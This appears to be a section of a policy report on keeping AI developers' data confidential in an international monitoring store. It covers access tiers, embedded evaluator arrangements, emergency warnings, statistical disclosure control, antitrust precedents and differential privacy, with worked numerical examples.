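A secretariat can take the principle further by letting each analyst read only some of the files. Suppose, for illustration, that it has 30 analysts, each with a 1 percent chance per year of leaking whatever they can read. If all of them can read Fenwold's file, the chance that at least one leaks it in a given year is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. If only five can read it, the chance falls to about 5 percent. Some leak would be just as likely as before, because there would still be 30 analysts, but each leak would expose fewer files.

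METR has to keep several competing developers' secrets at once. It sorts its information into six confidentiality levels and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda" (METR, 2026). Only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it produces. Staff practise answering awkward questions during their training, and METR keeps a record of slips and near misses. It warns staff against confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, since a listener can work out by elimination what it does have access to.

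Codenames would work less well in an AI data store. An analyst who reads about 12,000 chips at Eastmoor will know which company the record describes. Keeping records separate also makes checking harder, because someone has to compare Fenwold's training-run record with Marrick Cloud's capacity record to see whether they agree. A small cross-checking team could do this, but its members would see more than anyone else and would need the closest supervision.

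Requiring two people to approve a disclosure, each with a separate key, would help. The OPCW allows the Director-General or a single senior official to approve some of the most sensitive disclosures, which is quick but means that a government needs to pressure only one person. The danger with two people is that the second starts approving everything, including the improper requests the rule is meant to stop.

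Access logs don't prevent improper reading, but they make it easier to discover. The OPCW keeps a record of each time a staff member opens confidential material. METR sends most of its logs to a system that looks for unusual behaviour and escalates any alert unresolved after 12 hours. An AI data store could also show Country P who had opened its records. That would deter casual browsing, but it would also warn Country P when somebody suspected it of cheating.

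Finally, scheduled declassification gives each secret an end date. Under OPCW rules, by contrast, if a state doesn't set a date, the classification has no time limit and ending it requires the state's written consent. Even then, the OPCW needs a separate approval before it can publish the information. An AI data store could set an end date for each field on the day the data arrives, and require Country P to give reasons for an extension. The start and end dates of Fenwold's run could be released soon after the product launch, whereas a building's security arrangements should stay secret for as long as anyone uses the building.

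### Which nationalities may read which files?

The OPCW has to notify a state at least 30 days before letting an employee see confidential information about that state. The state can use the time to check the person's background. The chemical weapons treaty also lets states refuse individual inspectors.

There are good reasons to consider staff members' nationality when granting access. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and some UN inspectors in Iraq reported to their own embassies. The obvious rule would bar staff from reading their own country's records, so that they couldn't cover up for their government, and the records of their country's main rivals, so that they couldn't spy for it.

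But most people who understand large training runs work in American or Chinese companies, and many are citizens of one country or the other. The rule would keep them away from nearly all the important records. It would also treat people as suspects because of their nationality, including those who emigrated to escape the government they are suspected of serving. International bodies are meant to hire on competence and integrity, and a secretariat that kept its Chinese staff away from American files would soon face complaints of discrimination.

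States can also abuse a right to object. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, reportedly French and German. The agency's head condemned the decision, but Iran was formally entitled to make it.

A better rule might require an American and a Chinese analyst to open sensitive files together, so that each could watch the other. This would treat both nationalities alike and keep the expertise of both. States could still object to a particular person, but only a limited number of times, and they would have to give reasons.

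### What AI developers now accept

Developers have recently begun to give outsiders much more access, though on their own terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's in October 2026. The company's reasoning is relevant to a pooled store. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable but considers some information, such as compute and training information, too sensitive to publish, so evaluators see it and publish their conclusions.

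Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company-supplied equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions.

The formal terms of a review can be a poor guide to how much a company will remove. Under an earlier arrangement, Anthropic could have blocked all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it cut most of the best evidence. The difference probably arose because the first review drew only on an internal report, while the second team saw much more that a competitor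 would want. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Under the arrangements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI can ask for redactions and publication delays, though the details vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at the company and may explain publicly what limited their work. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI ask for cuts to confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses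 to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out tighter limits. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides any request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

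Several of these ideas would work in a treaty. Inspectors could read sensitive material on the developer's own computers and leave with only their conclusions. They could tell member states which conclusions depended on evidence they had to leave out. The ban on removing a finding because it is unfavourable is also worth copying word for word.

The rest would not work between rivals. Country Q wouldn't accept a report on Country P if P had chosen the inspectors, decided what they saw and edited the result, and if appeals went to a committee in P. Concern for its reputation gives a company some reason to treat METR well, but a government that thinks a military lead is at stake may not care about its reputation. Transluce's restriction on internal models would be especially hard to accept, because developers may never release their most powerful models. In a treaty, someone other than the inspected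 state has to decide disputes over access and redactions. That could be a panel with members from several countries that must rule by a fixed deadline, so that P couldn't win by stalling.

### Four tiers of access

Together, these rules suggest four access tiers, or classes of users who may each see a certain amount of detail. The table is illustrative, and no government has proposed it.

| Tier | Training runs | Computing capacity | Incidents |
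|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat analysts | The full record, for the assigned team only | The full record, including large customers | The full record, for the incident team only while a flaw remains open |
| Member states | Each developer's name and whether its runs stayed within the limit | National totals each quarter | Cause, harm and remedy, without the developer's name |
| Accredited researchers | Older runs without names, read on the secretariat's computers | Older national totals | Older incidents in technical detail, without names |
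| Public | Number of runs and of confirmed violations | World total | Number of incidents by type, and general lessons |

Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP. The analysts on Fenwold's team would see its 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its dates and its chips. Country Q would learn only that inspectors had confirmed Fenwold's runs were within the limit, so it couldn't calculate Fenwold's utilisation or guess the size of its model. National totals would protect Fenwold's data less well, since Fenwold might account for almost all of Country P's total.

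Unlike governments, researchers could study individual old runs. The secretariat can control a researcher more easily than a state, because it can check what the researcher takes away, ask who is paying for the work and cancel the contract. The OPCW requires outside experts to sign secrecy agreements before they see confidential information, and it notifies the state concerned. OpenAI's assessors must disclose conflicts of interest and observe cooling-off periods. An AI data store should require the same, so that a competitor can't hire someone who has just read Fenwold's records.

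### Could a member state pass everything to its own companies?

Critics of a pooled store can object that the second tier protects nobody, because once Country Q's government has a record, it can pass the record to Country Q's companies. OPCW rules are meant to prevent this by requiring states to protect what they receive at least as well as their own comparable secrets. States must also explain on request how they handle the information, but that explanation comes from the government under suspicion.

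The IAEA's experience suggests that the objection is sound. News agencies have often quoted its confidential reports on Iran within hours of their release to member states. Those leaks were easy to notice because they appeared in the press. If an official quietly gave Fenwold's figures to a company, the leak might go undetected.

The secretariat could mark each state's copy with small differences in wording or layout, so that a leaked document could be traced to the state that received it. This would not help if an official repeated a figure from the document in conversation. And where a government itself trains models, the official who receives a record may work for a competitor of the developer it describes.

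So the store's designers should assume that anything in the second tier will reach companies in every member state. That tier should leave out Fenwold's log of interruptions but can include the statement that Fenwold stayed within the limit, because a competitor gains very little from knowing that. Giving member states full records and relying on penalties would be a mistake, because the records could still reach companies.

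A government with a real suspicion would still need a way to find out more. Under OPCW rules, a state that needs another state's confidential information for a specific purpose, such as resolving a doubt about compliance, normally needs that state's consent. A state that was cheating could therefore block the request. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem for surprise inspections. Any member can demand an inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. An AI treaty could use a similar rule to let a mixed team examine the full file. Country Q would get the team's answer, but its companies would get nothing they could use.

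### When a warning can't wait

The access tiers would be dangerous if they delayed news of an attack. Companies that use the same faulty software as Fenwold are in the bottom tier, but they need to know about the attack at once.

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, offer a precedent. A state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of deciding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The WHO normally keeps the report from other states while it checks the facts and offers help. It can share the report more widely once it has declared an emergency or confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally. It can also share it if control measures are unlikely to work, if the state can't carry them out, or if travel and trade require immediate measures. It must consult the affected state but doesn't need its permission. It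 may also inform the public if other information about the outbreak is already public and people need an authoritative account.

The conditions that allow data to be shared before an emergency is formally declared matter a great deal. The WHO gave member states information about the new pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 5 January 2020 but didn't declare an emergency until 30 January. An AI warning that had to wait for a formal declaration could easily arrive after an attack was over.

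The CTBTO created such an exception only after the tsunami of December 2004, which killed more than 200,000 people around the Indian Ocean. Its stations can help to detect the earthquakes that cause tsunamis, but warning centres had no regular access to the data at the time. The CTBTO's members approved a permanent arrangement for sharing the data with warning centres in 2006. An AI treaty should include an emergency rule from the start.

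One possible rule would let two duty officers from different countries release a warning if the same flaw or behaviour could affect others and the developer can't contain it alone. They would consult Country P, which would have two hours to reply but couldn't veto the release. The warning would include the name of the affected software and a temporary defence, such as switching off a feature. It would leave out Fenwold's name, its unreleased model and the technical details of the attack.

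Even a limited warning could help attackers. Some member states have their own hackers, and once those hackers know which product to examine, AI agents may find the flaw quickly. The supplier should therefore get the warning first and have a few hours to prepare a defence, unless somebody is already exploiting the flaw. Member states and companies should then get the warning at the same time, because a government that got it earlier could use the flaw against companies that hadn't yet received the warning.

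## How much do rounding, grouping and delay protect?

Most readers of a pooled store would see totals and summaries, but a total can reveal the figures that went into it, especially if only a few developers contributed. National statistical offices have long had this problem, and the secretariat could borrow their rules for deciding which totals they can publish.

### When is a total safe to publish?

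*CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, Linehan and Dineen's guide for Ireland's statistics office, covers three rules for finding unsafe totals. The simplest requires a minimum number of contributors, such as three. With only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. But this rule doesn't account for the size of each contribution. If Fenwold has 98 of 100 units and two small companies have one each, the total passes, and anyone who knows that Fenwold dominates can guess its figure almost exactly.

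A dominance rule takes the size of each contribution into account. For example, an office might withhold any total if the two largest contributors account for more than 85 percent of it.

The p% rule is based on what a competitor could work out. The second-largest contributor is in the best position to estimate the largest one's figure, because it can subtract the most from the total. The total is unsafe if this gives an upper bound less than p percent above the true figure:

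T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

Here T is the total, x₁ is the largest contribution and x₂ is the second largest. The left side is what everyone else contributed, which is also the amount by which the second-largest contributor's bound is too high. With p = 15, two totals of 100 can get opposite results:

| Contributions | Upper bound on the largest | How much too high | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 12, 8 | 100 − 30 = 70 | 40% | Safe |
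| 60, 35, 3, 2 | 100 − 35 = 65 | 8% | Unsafe |

The 85 percent dominance rule gives the same results here, but it would also withhold a total made up of 45, 44, 6 and 5. The second-largest contributor to that total could work out only that the largest contributed at most 56, which is 24 percent above the actual 45. The p% rule would allow that total, and probably suits a store better because a store will have few totals to publish anyway.

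The p% rule assumes that the competitor knows nothing about the smaller contributors, which isn't realistic for AI. Suppose the company with 30 units in the table's first row learns from satellite photographs that the two smallest companies have 20 units between them, give or take 30 percent. It can then work out that the largest has between 44 and 56 units, which is within 12 percent of the true figure. A stricter version, the pq rule, allows for this kind of outside knowledge. Fewer totals will pass the pq rule as outsiders get better at estimating the size of data centres.

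### Hiding one figure means hiding others

Withholding an unsafe figure isn't enough if readers can recover it from the rest of the table. Suppose four countries have 90, 40, 15 and 5 units of computing capacity, and Fenwold owns all 90 units in Country P. If the secretariat leaves out P's figure but publishes the other three and the world total of 150, anyone can subtract and get 90.

The usual answer is secondary suppression, which means hiding some safe figures as well. According to *Statistical Disclosure Control*, a glossary of these methods, the pattern of hidden figures has to leave enough doubt about the risky ones while hiding as little as possible. Here the secretariat might also hide the figure for the country with 15 units. Most readers would then know only that the two hidden figures add up to 105. But the country with 15 could still subtract its own figure from that total to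 find P's.

The secretariat therefore has to hide the figures of at least two other countries. If it hides the two smallest, the country with 15 units can still put P at no more than 95, which is 6 percent too high. If it hides the countries with 40 and 15 units, the lowest upper limit anyone can work out for P is 105, about 17 percent too high, which satisfies the p% rule. The published table then contains only the world total and the smallest country's 5 units, so it is of little use.

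Statistics Netherlands' methods also include restructuring tables and rounding. Combining Country P with the country that has 40 units doesn't help, because that country can subtract its own 40 from the combined figure. Combining all four just gives the world total.

### What a change in the total gives away

A total that is safe on its own can reveal a contributor's figure once the next total is published. If a total rises from 100 to 118 when one developer joins and the others' figures are unchanged, the newcomer's figure is 18. This is called differencing, and it works however many developers are in the total. It also works when a developer leaves.

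Rounding to the nearest 10 helps somewhat. Readers would see 100 and then 120, so the true totals could be anywhere from 95 to 105 and from 115 to 125, and the newcomer's figure anywhere from 10 to 30. The secretariat could also wait and add several newcomers at once, if their combined figure would pass the p% rule by itself. In practice the other developers' figures usually change too, which adds some uncertainty about the newcomer's figure, but a competitor can still subtract its own change.

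Differencing also works on two totals published together. The first totals under New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, listed 521 deployed missiles and bombers for Russia, and 865 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* subtracted the first from the second and concluded that Russia had 344 that were not deployed, mainly retired missiles. The two countries had not published that number. The same subtraction on later figures in the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2012) gives 881 − 494 = 387, so anyone could see that Russia's non-deployed stock had grown by 43.

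### An industry with few contributors

These problems would come up often in AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five top developers. If a store published totals for that group by country, most countries would have no entry, and several others would have a single contributor. Breaking the figures down further by chip type or quarter would leave even fewer developers in each total.

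Totals that include ordinary cloud computing are safer. Epoch AI finds that the top developers don't use much of the world's AI computing capacity, so a national count of all AI chips would include many other owners. But it expects that they may capture a much larger share within a few years. A total that passes the p% rule in 2027 might fail it in 2029, so the secretariat would have to repeat the test before every release.

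Grouping does little to hide who is behind large training runs, because there are so few of them. A total for all runs above 10²⁶ FLOP in one quarter might cover only one or two, and people in the industry would have a fair idea whose they were.

Rounding a single run's compute protects some facts much better than others. If the store reports Fenwold's exact figure of 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a competitor who also knows the chips and dates could calculate that Fenwold got 40 percent of the chips' rated speed. If the store reports only "between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶", the competitor could calculate only that Fenwold got between 10 and 96 percent, which is too wide a range to be useful.

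The model's size is harder to hide than its compute. Under the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, size is proportional to the square root of compute, so a tenfold range in compute gives only about a threefold range in size, from about 290 billion to 910 billion parameters. The rule of thumb is itself unreliable, which adds uncertainty about size.

Ranges also reveal extra information whenever a figure crosses a boundary. If Marrick Cloud's reported capacity changes from "20,000 to 40,000 chips" to "40,000 to 80,000 chips", readers can guess that it now has slightly more than 40,000, unless it has just opened a very large data center.

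### How quickly do old figures lose their value?

Delay protects more when the figures change quickly. If the compute of the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a six-month-old figure is half the present level and a year-old figure is a quarter. The latest measured rate is slightly higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts growth in training compute for the most advanced language models at fivefold a year since 2020 (90 percent interval fourfold to sixfold), or a doubling every 5.2 months.

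If growth is g-fold a year, a figure that is t years old shows 1/gᵗ of the present level:

| Age of the figure | Fourfold growth | Fivefold growth | Sixfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 71% | 67% | 64% |
| 6 months | 50% | 45% | 41% |
| 1 year | 25% | 20% | 17% |
| 2 years | 6% | 4% | 3% |

Growth this regular lets readers undo most of the protection that delay provides. Suppose a year-old record gives the largest run as 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A reader multiplies by five and estimates that the largest run is now 10²⁷. If growth was really fourfold or sixfold, the true figure is 8 × 10²⁶ or 1.2 × 10²⁷, so the estimate is still within 25% of it.

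Growth could slow, though. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. At the rate it measured, developers would reach that limit around 2027. If they didn't compensate by using more chips, growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and a reader who kept multiplying by five would overestimate each year's growth by 40 percent.

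Extrapolation is also much less reliable for one company than for the industry. The interval of four to six describes the average trend, but a particular developer might double its compute one year and increase it twentyfold the next. A year's delay therefore hides little about where the industry stands, but quite a lot about whether Fenwold is ahead of the trend or behind it.

Unfortunately, departures from the trend are also what a warning system has to catch. Suppose Country Q secretly starts to increase its training compute tenfold a year when everyone expects fivefold. With a year's delay, the first signs reach other countries a year after the surge begins, and by then Q's runs are already twice as large as the others would have predicted. **The same delay that stops a competitor from reacting to Fenwold stops a government from reacting to Q.**

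How long a figure stays useful also depends on what it describes. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centres take about two years to build, so a six-month-old construction plan is still useful. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, so a year-old sales figure is still 40 percent of the current one. Delay does almost nothing to hide a site's location, because the location doesn't change.

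The secretariat would also have to decide when the delay starts. If a six-month delay started when a run began, the secretariat would publish the details of a nine-month run while it was still going. It would be safer to count from the end of the run, or from the product's launch if that comes soon afterwards.

### Nuclear totals and limited cameras

New START is the best example of publishing totals while keeping the details confidential. The United States and Russia exchanged a detailed database and could inspect each other's bases. The *New START Treaty* let them publish three totals for each side: deployed missiles and bombers, the warheads counted for them, and all launchers and bombers, deployed or not. They could not publish coordinates, site diagrams or the unique identifiers of individual weapons unless both agreed. Each country could also publish data about its own forces.

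Before the New START totals were released, an American official told the Federation of American Scientists that it was still undecided whether the public would get even very general numbers, according to the Federation's *New START Data Exchange*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *New START*.

This arrangement would partly work for AI. The locations in a store would help a saboteur, so they could stay confidential in the same way. But New START's totals were safe to publish because each described a government's own arsenal, and both governments had agreed to reveal that much. Country P's total could describe Fenwold, a private company that had made no such agreement. The public could also accept New START's totals partly because the rival state had the full data and could check it. If an AI store gave rival states only totals, nobody outside the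 secretariat could check the data behind them.

The *Treaty On Open Skies* limits detail at collection. It defines resolution as the smallest distance at which two objects on the ground look separate. Photographic and video cameras may resolve no finer than 30 centimetres, infrared scanners 50 centimetres and radar three metres. Every sensor must be commercially available to all members.

Within those limits, any member of the treaty can request copies of the data from any flight, though it may use them only for the treaty's purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* explains that the flights gave states without their own satellites a way to take part. Many members of an AI store would be in a similar position.

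Collecting less detail protects against theft as well as misuse, because detail that was never collected, such as a 10-centimetre photograph, can't be stolen. Fenwold could report its compute to an AI store as a range and keep the exact figure in its own logs. If the limit on training were 10²⁶ FLOP, the treaty could make 10²⁶ a boundary between two ranges, so that rounding would never hide a violation. Inspectors would still have to see the exact figure to confirm that Fenwold had reported the right range, but they could see it on Fenwold's premises.

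### The antitrust safety zone

Competition regulators have tried to define when companies can safely see one another's data, because they worry that companies that know their competitors' prices and plans will compete less. The Justice Department and FTC's *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care* (1996) set out a "safety zone" within which the agencies would not normally challenge American hospitals and other health care providers for exchanging prices and costs. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana, a third party had to manage the collection, the data that providers saw had to be more than three months old, and each statistic had to combine data from at least five providers, with none accounting for more than 25 percent of it.

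These conditions are much stricter than the p% rule. If no contributor has more than a quarter of the total, the second largest can subtract its own share and still be left with at least three-quarters, so its upper limit for the largest contribution is at least three times the true figure. Contributions of 50, 30, 12 and 8 pass the p% rule but fail these conditions on two counts, because there are only four contributors and two of them have more than 25 percent of the total. Totals for the leading AI developers would probably fail too.

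Yet the Justice Department withdrew the safety zone in February 2023, calling the statements "overly permissive" on information sharing, and the FTC did the same later that year. Mekki (2023), then a senior official in the department's antitrust division, gave the reasons in *Remarks at GCR Live*. She said that algorithms can find value in data more than three months old, and that having five contributors is no guarantee against harm, especially if together they hold most of the market. She also pointed to *Todd v. Exxon*, in which 14 oil and petrochemical companies had shared data on pay. The data looked somewhat aggregated, but the court concluded that the companies could disaggregate it.

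In a more recent case, Agri Stats collected data from nearly all the large American meat processors and sent them detailed reports without company names attached to the figures. The government's complaint, published in the Federal Register as *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), alleges that processors could still use the reports to forecast what their competitors would do. In 2009 the head of one chicken company told investors he saw no reason to raise production, because Agri Stats's information led him to believe that "nobody's going to ramp up". Some product categories had only two participating companies, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), so each could easily identify the other's figure.

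The government's economist found that after processors stopped taking part, pork prices fell by up to 14.7 percent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent. Agri Stats argued that no empirical evidence showed higher prices across the market, and the case settled just before trial, so no court has tested the estimates. Even if they are too high, managers paid millions of dollars for the reports, which suggests that the reports contained useful information about their competitors.

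WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) points out that the proposed settlement of May 2026 would bind only Agri Stats and doesn't offer the kind of general guidance the agencies withdrew. Agri Stats would have to stop sharing sales reports. Its other data could be newer than the safety zone allowed, since it would only have to be at least 45 days old on average, or at least 90 days for decisions about how much to produce. It couldn't reveal the number or names of the companies a figure covers, and many figures could be no more specific than quartiles. It would also have to sell its reports to any interested buyer on similar terms, so meat buyers could see what the processors see.

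Forty-five days would be too short for AI. If a figure grows fivefold a year, its 45-day-old value is still 82 percent of the current one. More useful than the number of days is the Justice Department's general point that age and detail are matters of degree. The department notes that months-old data can still be current if companies renew their contracts only once a year. By that reasoning, a store should set a separate delay for each field, based on how often developers change their plans.

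Antitrust law could also apply to the store itself. If Fenwold learned from the store that no competitor was planning a larger run, it might postpone its own. That is what the government accused the chicken companies of doing, though some people would welcome it here as a way to slow a dangerous race. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a report that AI companies were unsure what they could lawfully tell one another about attempts to copy their models. In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department asked for comments on new guidance, including on data sharing. A treaty and the laws that implement it should specify clearly which exchanges are legal.

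### Which uses survive?

How much the secretariat can round, group or delay the data depends on how each reader wants to use it. The table assumes a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| What readers get | What they can still do | What they can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Exact records after a year | Study past runs and check old claims of compliance | React to a surge or an attack |
| Current ranges with a boundary at the limit | See whether a run broke the limit | Calculate utilisation or follow small changes |
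| Current national totals | Compare countries and notice a large surge | Tell which developer is responsible, if there are enough of them |
| Yearly world totals | Follow the growth of the industry | Check any country or company |
| Counts of incidents by type | See which problems are becoming more common | Fix a particular flaw |

Wide ranges can hide a lot of growth. If a developer's largest run grows fivefold a year, it takes about 17 months to grow tenfold, so a developer reporting in tenfold ranges might stay in the same range for more than a year. A range that only doubles from bottom to top covers about five months of growth. It would reveal a surge sooner, but it would also give competitors a much better estimate of the run's size.

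A current total is hardest to protect when a country has only one large developer. Country Q needs Country P's total to judge whether P is racing ahead, but Fenwold is P's only large developer, so the total is also Fenwold's own figure. Grouping can't protect it because there is nobody to group Fenwold with, and delay would make it useless as a warning. The secretariat could publish a wide range, or add random noise and accept that Q will sometimes be misled.

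## Can differential privacy work with only a few developers?

Random noise protects Fenwold only if there is enough of it, but too much makes the total useless. Differential privacy, which researchers first defined in 2006, lets the secretariat calculate how much to add. It limits how much one contributor's data can change the probability of any published result. If Fenwold withdrew its data, any given result would be about as likely as before, so readers can't learn much about Fenwold from the result.

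### The definition

Near and Darais (2023) give the formal definition in a draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a guide from the American standards agency NIST. Take any two datasets, D₁ and D₂, that differ only in one contributor's data, and any set S of possible results. A method M of producing statistics is ε-differentially private if:

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

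Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number that the secretariat chooses. A smaller ε gives more protection but requires more noise. At ε = 1, no result can be more than 2.72 times as likely with Fenwold's data as without it. If a rival thought there was a 50 percent chance that Fenwold had trained a large model this year, the published total could raise that estimate to at most 73 percent.

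This limit holds no matter what the rival already knows, whereas the p% rule can fail if a competitor has satellite photographs of the smaller contributors' sites. But differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from photographing Fenwold's own sites, and it doesn't hide facts that would be visible without Fenwold's data. If the store shows that developers in general doubled their compute, a rival can guess that Fenwold did too. Near and Darais also warn that a thief who copies the raw records gets them without any noise.

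The secretariat also has to decide what counts as one contributor. In a census it is usually a person, but in a store of AI monitoring data it has to be a whole developer, with all its records. If the secretariat protected each incident report separately, it would add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 at ε = 1, because one report changes the count by only 1. If Fenwold then joined with 20 reports, the published count would rise by about 20, and readers could estimate Fenwold's number closely. For all 20 reports together the guarantee is only ε = 20, which allows a result to be up to 485 million times as likely with Fenwold's data as without it.

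### Adding the noise

The Laplace mechanism is the simplest way to protect a total. It has four steps:

1. Choose a cap, C, and count any developer's figure above C as C.
2. Add up the capped figures.
3. Draw a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale b = C/ε. This distribution peaks at zero, and a value becomes 2.72 times less likely with every further distance b from zero.
4. Publish the sum plus the random number.

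With the cap, Fenwold can change the sum by at most C. Shifting the distribution by C changes the likelihood of any result by at most a factor of e^(C/b), which equals e^ε, as the definition requires. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × b.

Suppose 12 developers report their training compute in units of 10²⁵ FLOP. Each report is capped at 10 units, the true total is 60 and ε is 1. The noise has a scale of 10 and a standard deviation of about 14, or 24 percent of the total. The published figure will be within 30 units of the true one 95 percent of the time, so readers learn little more than that the total is probably between 30 and 90.

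Now suppose 200 developers report 3,000 minor incidents, with a cap of 20 reports each. The standard deviation of the noise is about 28, which is twice as large as before but only about 1 percent of the total.

The number of developers matters here, not the number of incidents. If there are n developers and the average one contributes a fraction f of the cap, the standard deviation as a share of the total is:

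√2 / (ε × n × f)

In the compute case, n is 12 and f is one half. The store would need 57 developers to reduce the noise to 5 percent of the total without changing ε or f, and there aren't that many companies training the largest models.

Noise doesn't solve the problem of a country with one large developer any better than grouping does. If Fenwold is Country P's only large developer and used 4.1 units, noise with a standard deviation of 14 would make the published figure useless, pushing it below zero a third of the time.

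Incident counts can be broken down further. If the cap of 20 applies to all of a developer's reports together, the secretariat can split the 3,000 incidents into ten types and add the same noise to each, still at ε = 1. A type with 300 incidents would be off by about 9 percent. A type with only 15 would be too small to distinguish from the noise, which is a drawback because governments most need to hear about rare and serious kinds of accidents.

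### What the cap hides

The cap distorts the figures of the largest developers, which matter most for monitoring. Suppose that one of the 12 developers used 40 units and the other 11 used 50 between them. The true total is 90, but the secretariat counts the largest developer as 10 and gets 60. If that developer had grown from 10 units to 40 in a year, the capped total would have stayed at 60, and a government watching for a surge would have missed it.

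Raising the cap to 40 would include all the growth, but the noise would have a standard deviation of 57, or 63 percent of the true total.

The secretariat also can't set the cap at the largest developer's figure, because publishing the cap would reveal that figure. It would have to choose the cap in advance from public information. If compute grows fivefold a year, a cap equal to the largest developer's compute would be only a fifth of that developer's compute a year later.

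### Four releases a year

Each new release reveals a little more. If the true total stayed at 60 all year, a reader could average the four quarterly figures and halve the noise, from 14 to 7. Under the basic rule for combining releases, the values of ε add up, so four quarterly releases at ε = 1 give ε = 4 for the year. The guarantee then allows a set of results to be up to 55 times as likely with Fenwold's data as without it.

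The table shows what different values of ε would mean for a single release. The rival in the second column starts out 50 percent sure that a claim about Fenwold is true.

| ε | How sure the rival could become | Noise in a compute total of 60 | Noise in a count of 3,000 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 57 (94%) | 113 (4%) |
| 1 | 73% | 14 (24%) | 28 (1%) |
| 4 | 98% | 3.5 (6%) | 7 (0.2%) |
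| 10 | 99.995% | 1.4 (2%) | 2.8 (0.1%) |

To keep the whole year at ε = 1, the secretariat could use only 0.25 for each quarter. The incident counts would still be useful, but the noise in the compute total would be almost as large as the total. At ε = 4, the compute total would be fairly accurate, but the guarantee would give Fenwold very little protection.

Near and Darais call the overall limit a privacy budget. If Country Q asked for an extra table by chip type, the secretariat would have to draw on the same budget to produce it, and refuse further requests once the budget was used up.

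Better accounting of privacy loss helps somewhat. With Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, one measure of privacy loss only doubles over four equal releases, according to a formula in Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*. But Near and Darais see no significant advantage in such variants of differential privacy for a body that publishes only a few statistics.

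### What the US census did

NIST issued its final guidelines on differential privacy in March 2025 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). NIST said the changes from the draft were meant to make the language more precise. Gary Howarth, a NIST scientist, pointed out that small groups stand out and may need more noise. The draft says that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. It also says that many real systems have used values between 1 and 20, and that values near the top of that range don't always provide meaningful privacy.

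The 2020 US census is the most disputed of these systems. American law requires the Census Bureau to keep people's answers secret. From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau did this by swapping the records of similar households. According to *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, 2026), the Bureau's own tests then showed that someone with commercial datasets could re-identify more than 52 million people in the 2010 census. For 2020 the Bureau switched to differential privacy, adding noise to the detailed figures that states use to draw voting districts but not to the state populations that determine seats in Congress.

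The Bureau reported ε = 19.61 for the voting-district data, but Terada and colleagues found that much of this figure was due to how the Bureau had converted its guarantee into a single number. Suppose an attacker is trying to tell whether someone's true answer was A or B, and accepts a 1 percent chance of concluding B when the answer was A. With ε = 19.61, the attacker could recognise a true B almost every time. Terada and colleagues calculate that the original guarantee is as strict as ε = 4.25 against this attack, which would limit the attacker to recognising a true B about 70 percent of the time. That is much better, but at ε = 1 the limit would be 2.7 percent.

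*Census TopDown* (2022), a study of the system's effects on voting districts, reports that the Bureau also adjusted the results after adding the noise, to make them plausible. It describes the system's overall privacy guarantees as poorly understood.

Many users feared the figures would be unusable. Alabama sued in 2021 to stop the noise, but the case was dropped and states drew their maps with the noisy data (Michigan Public, *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026).

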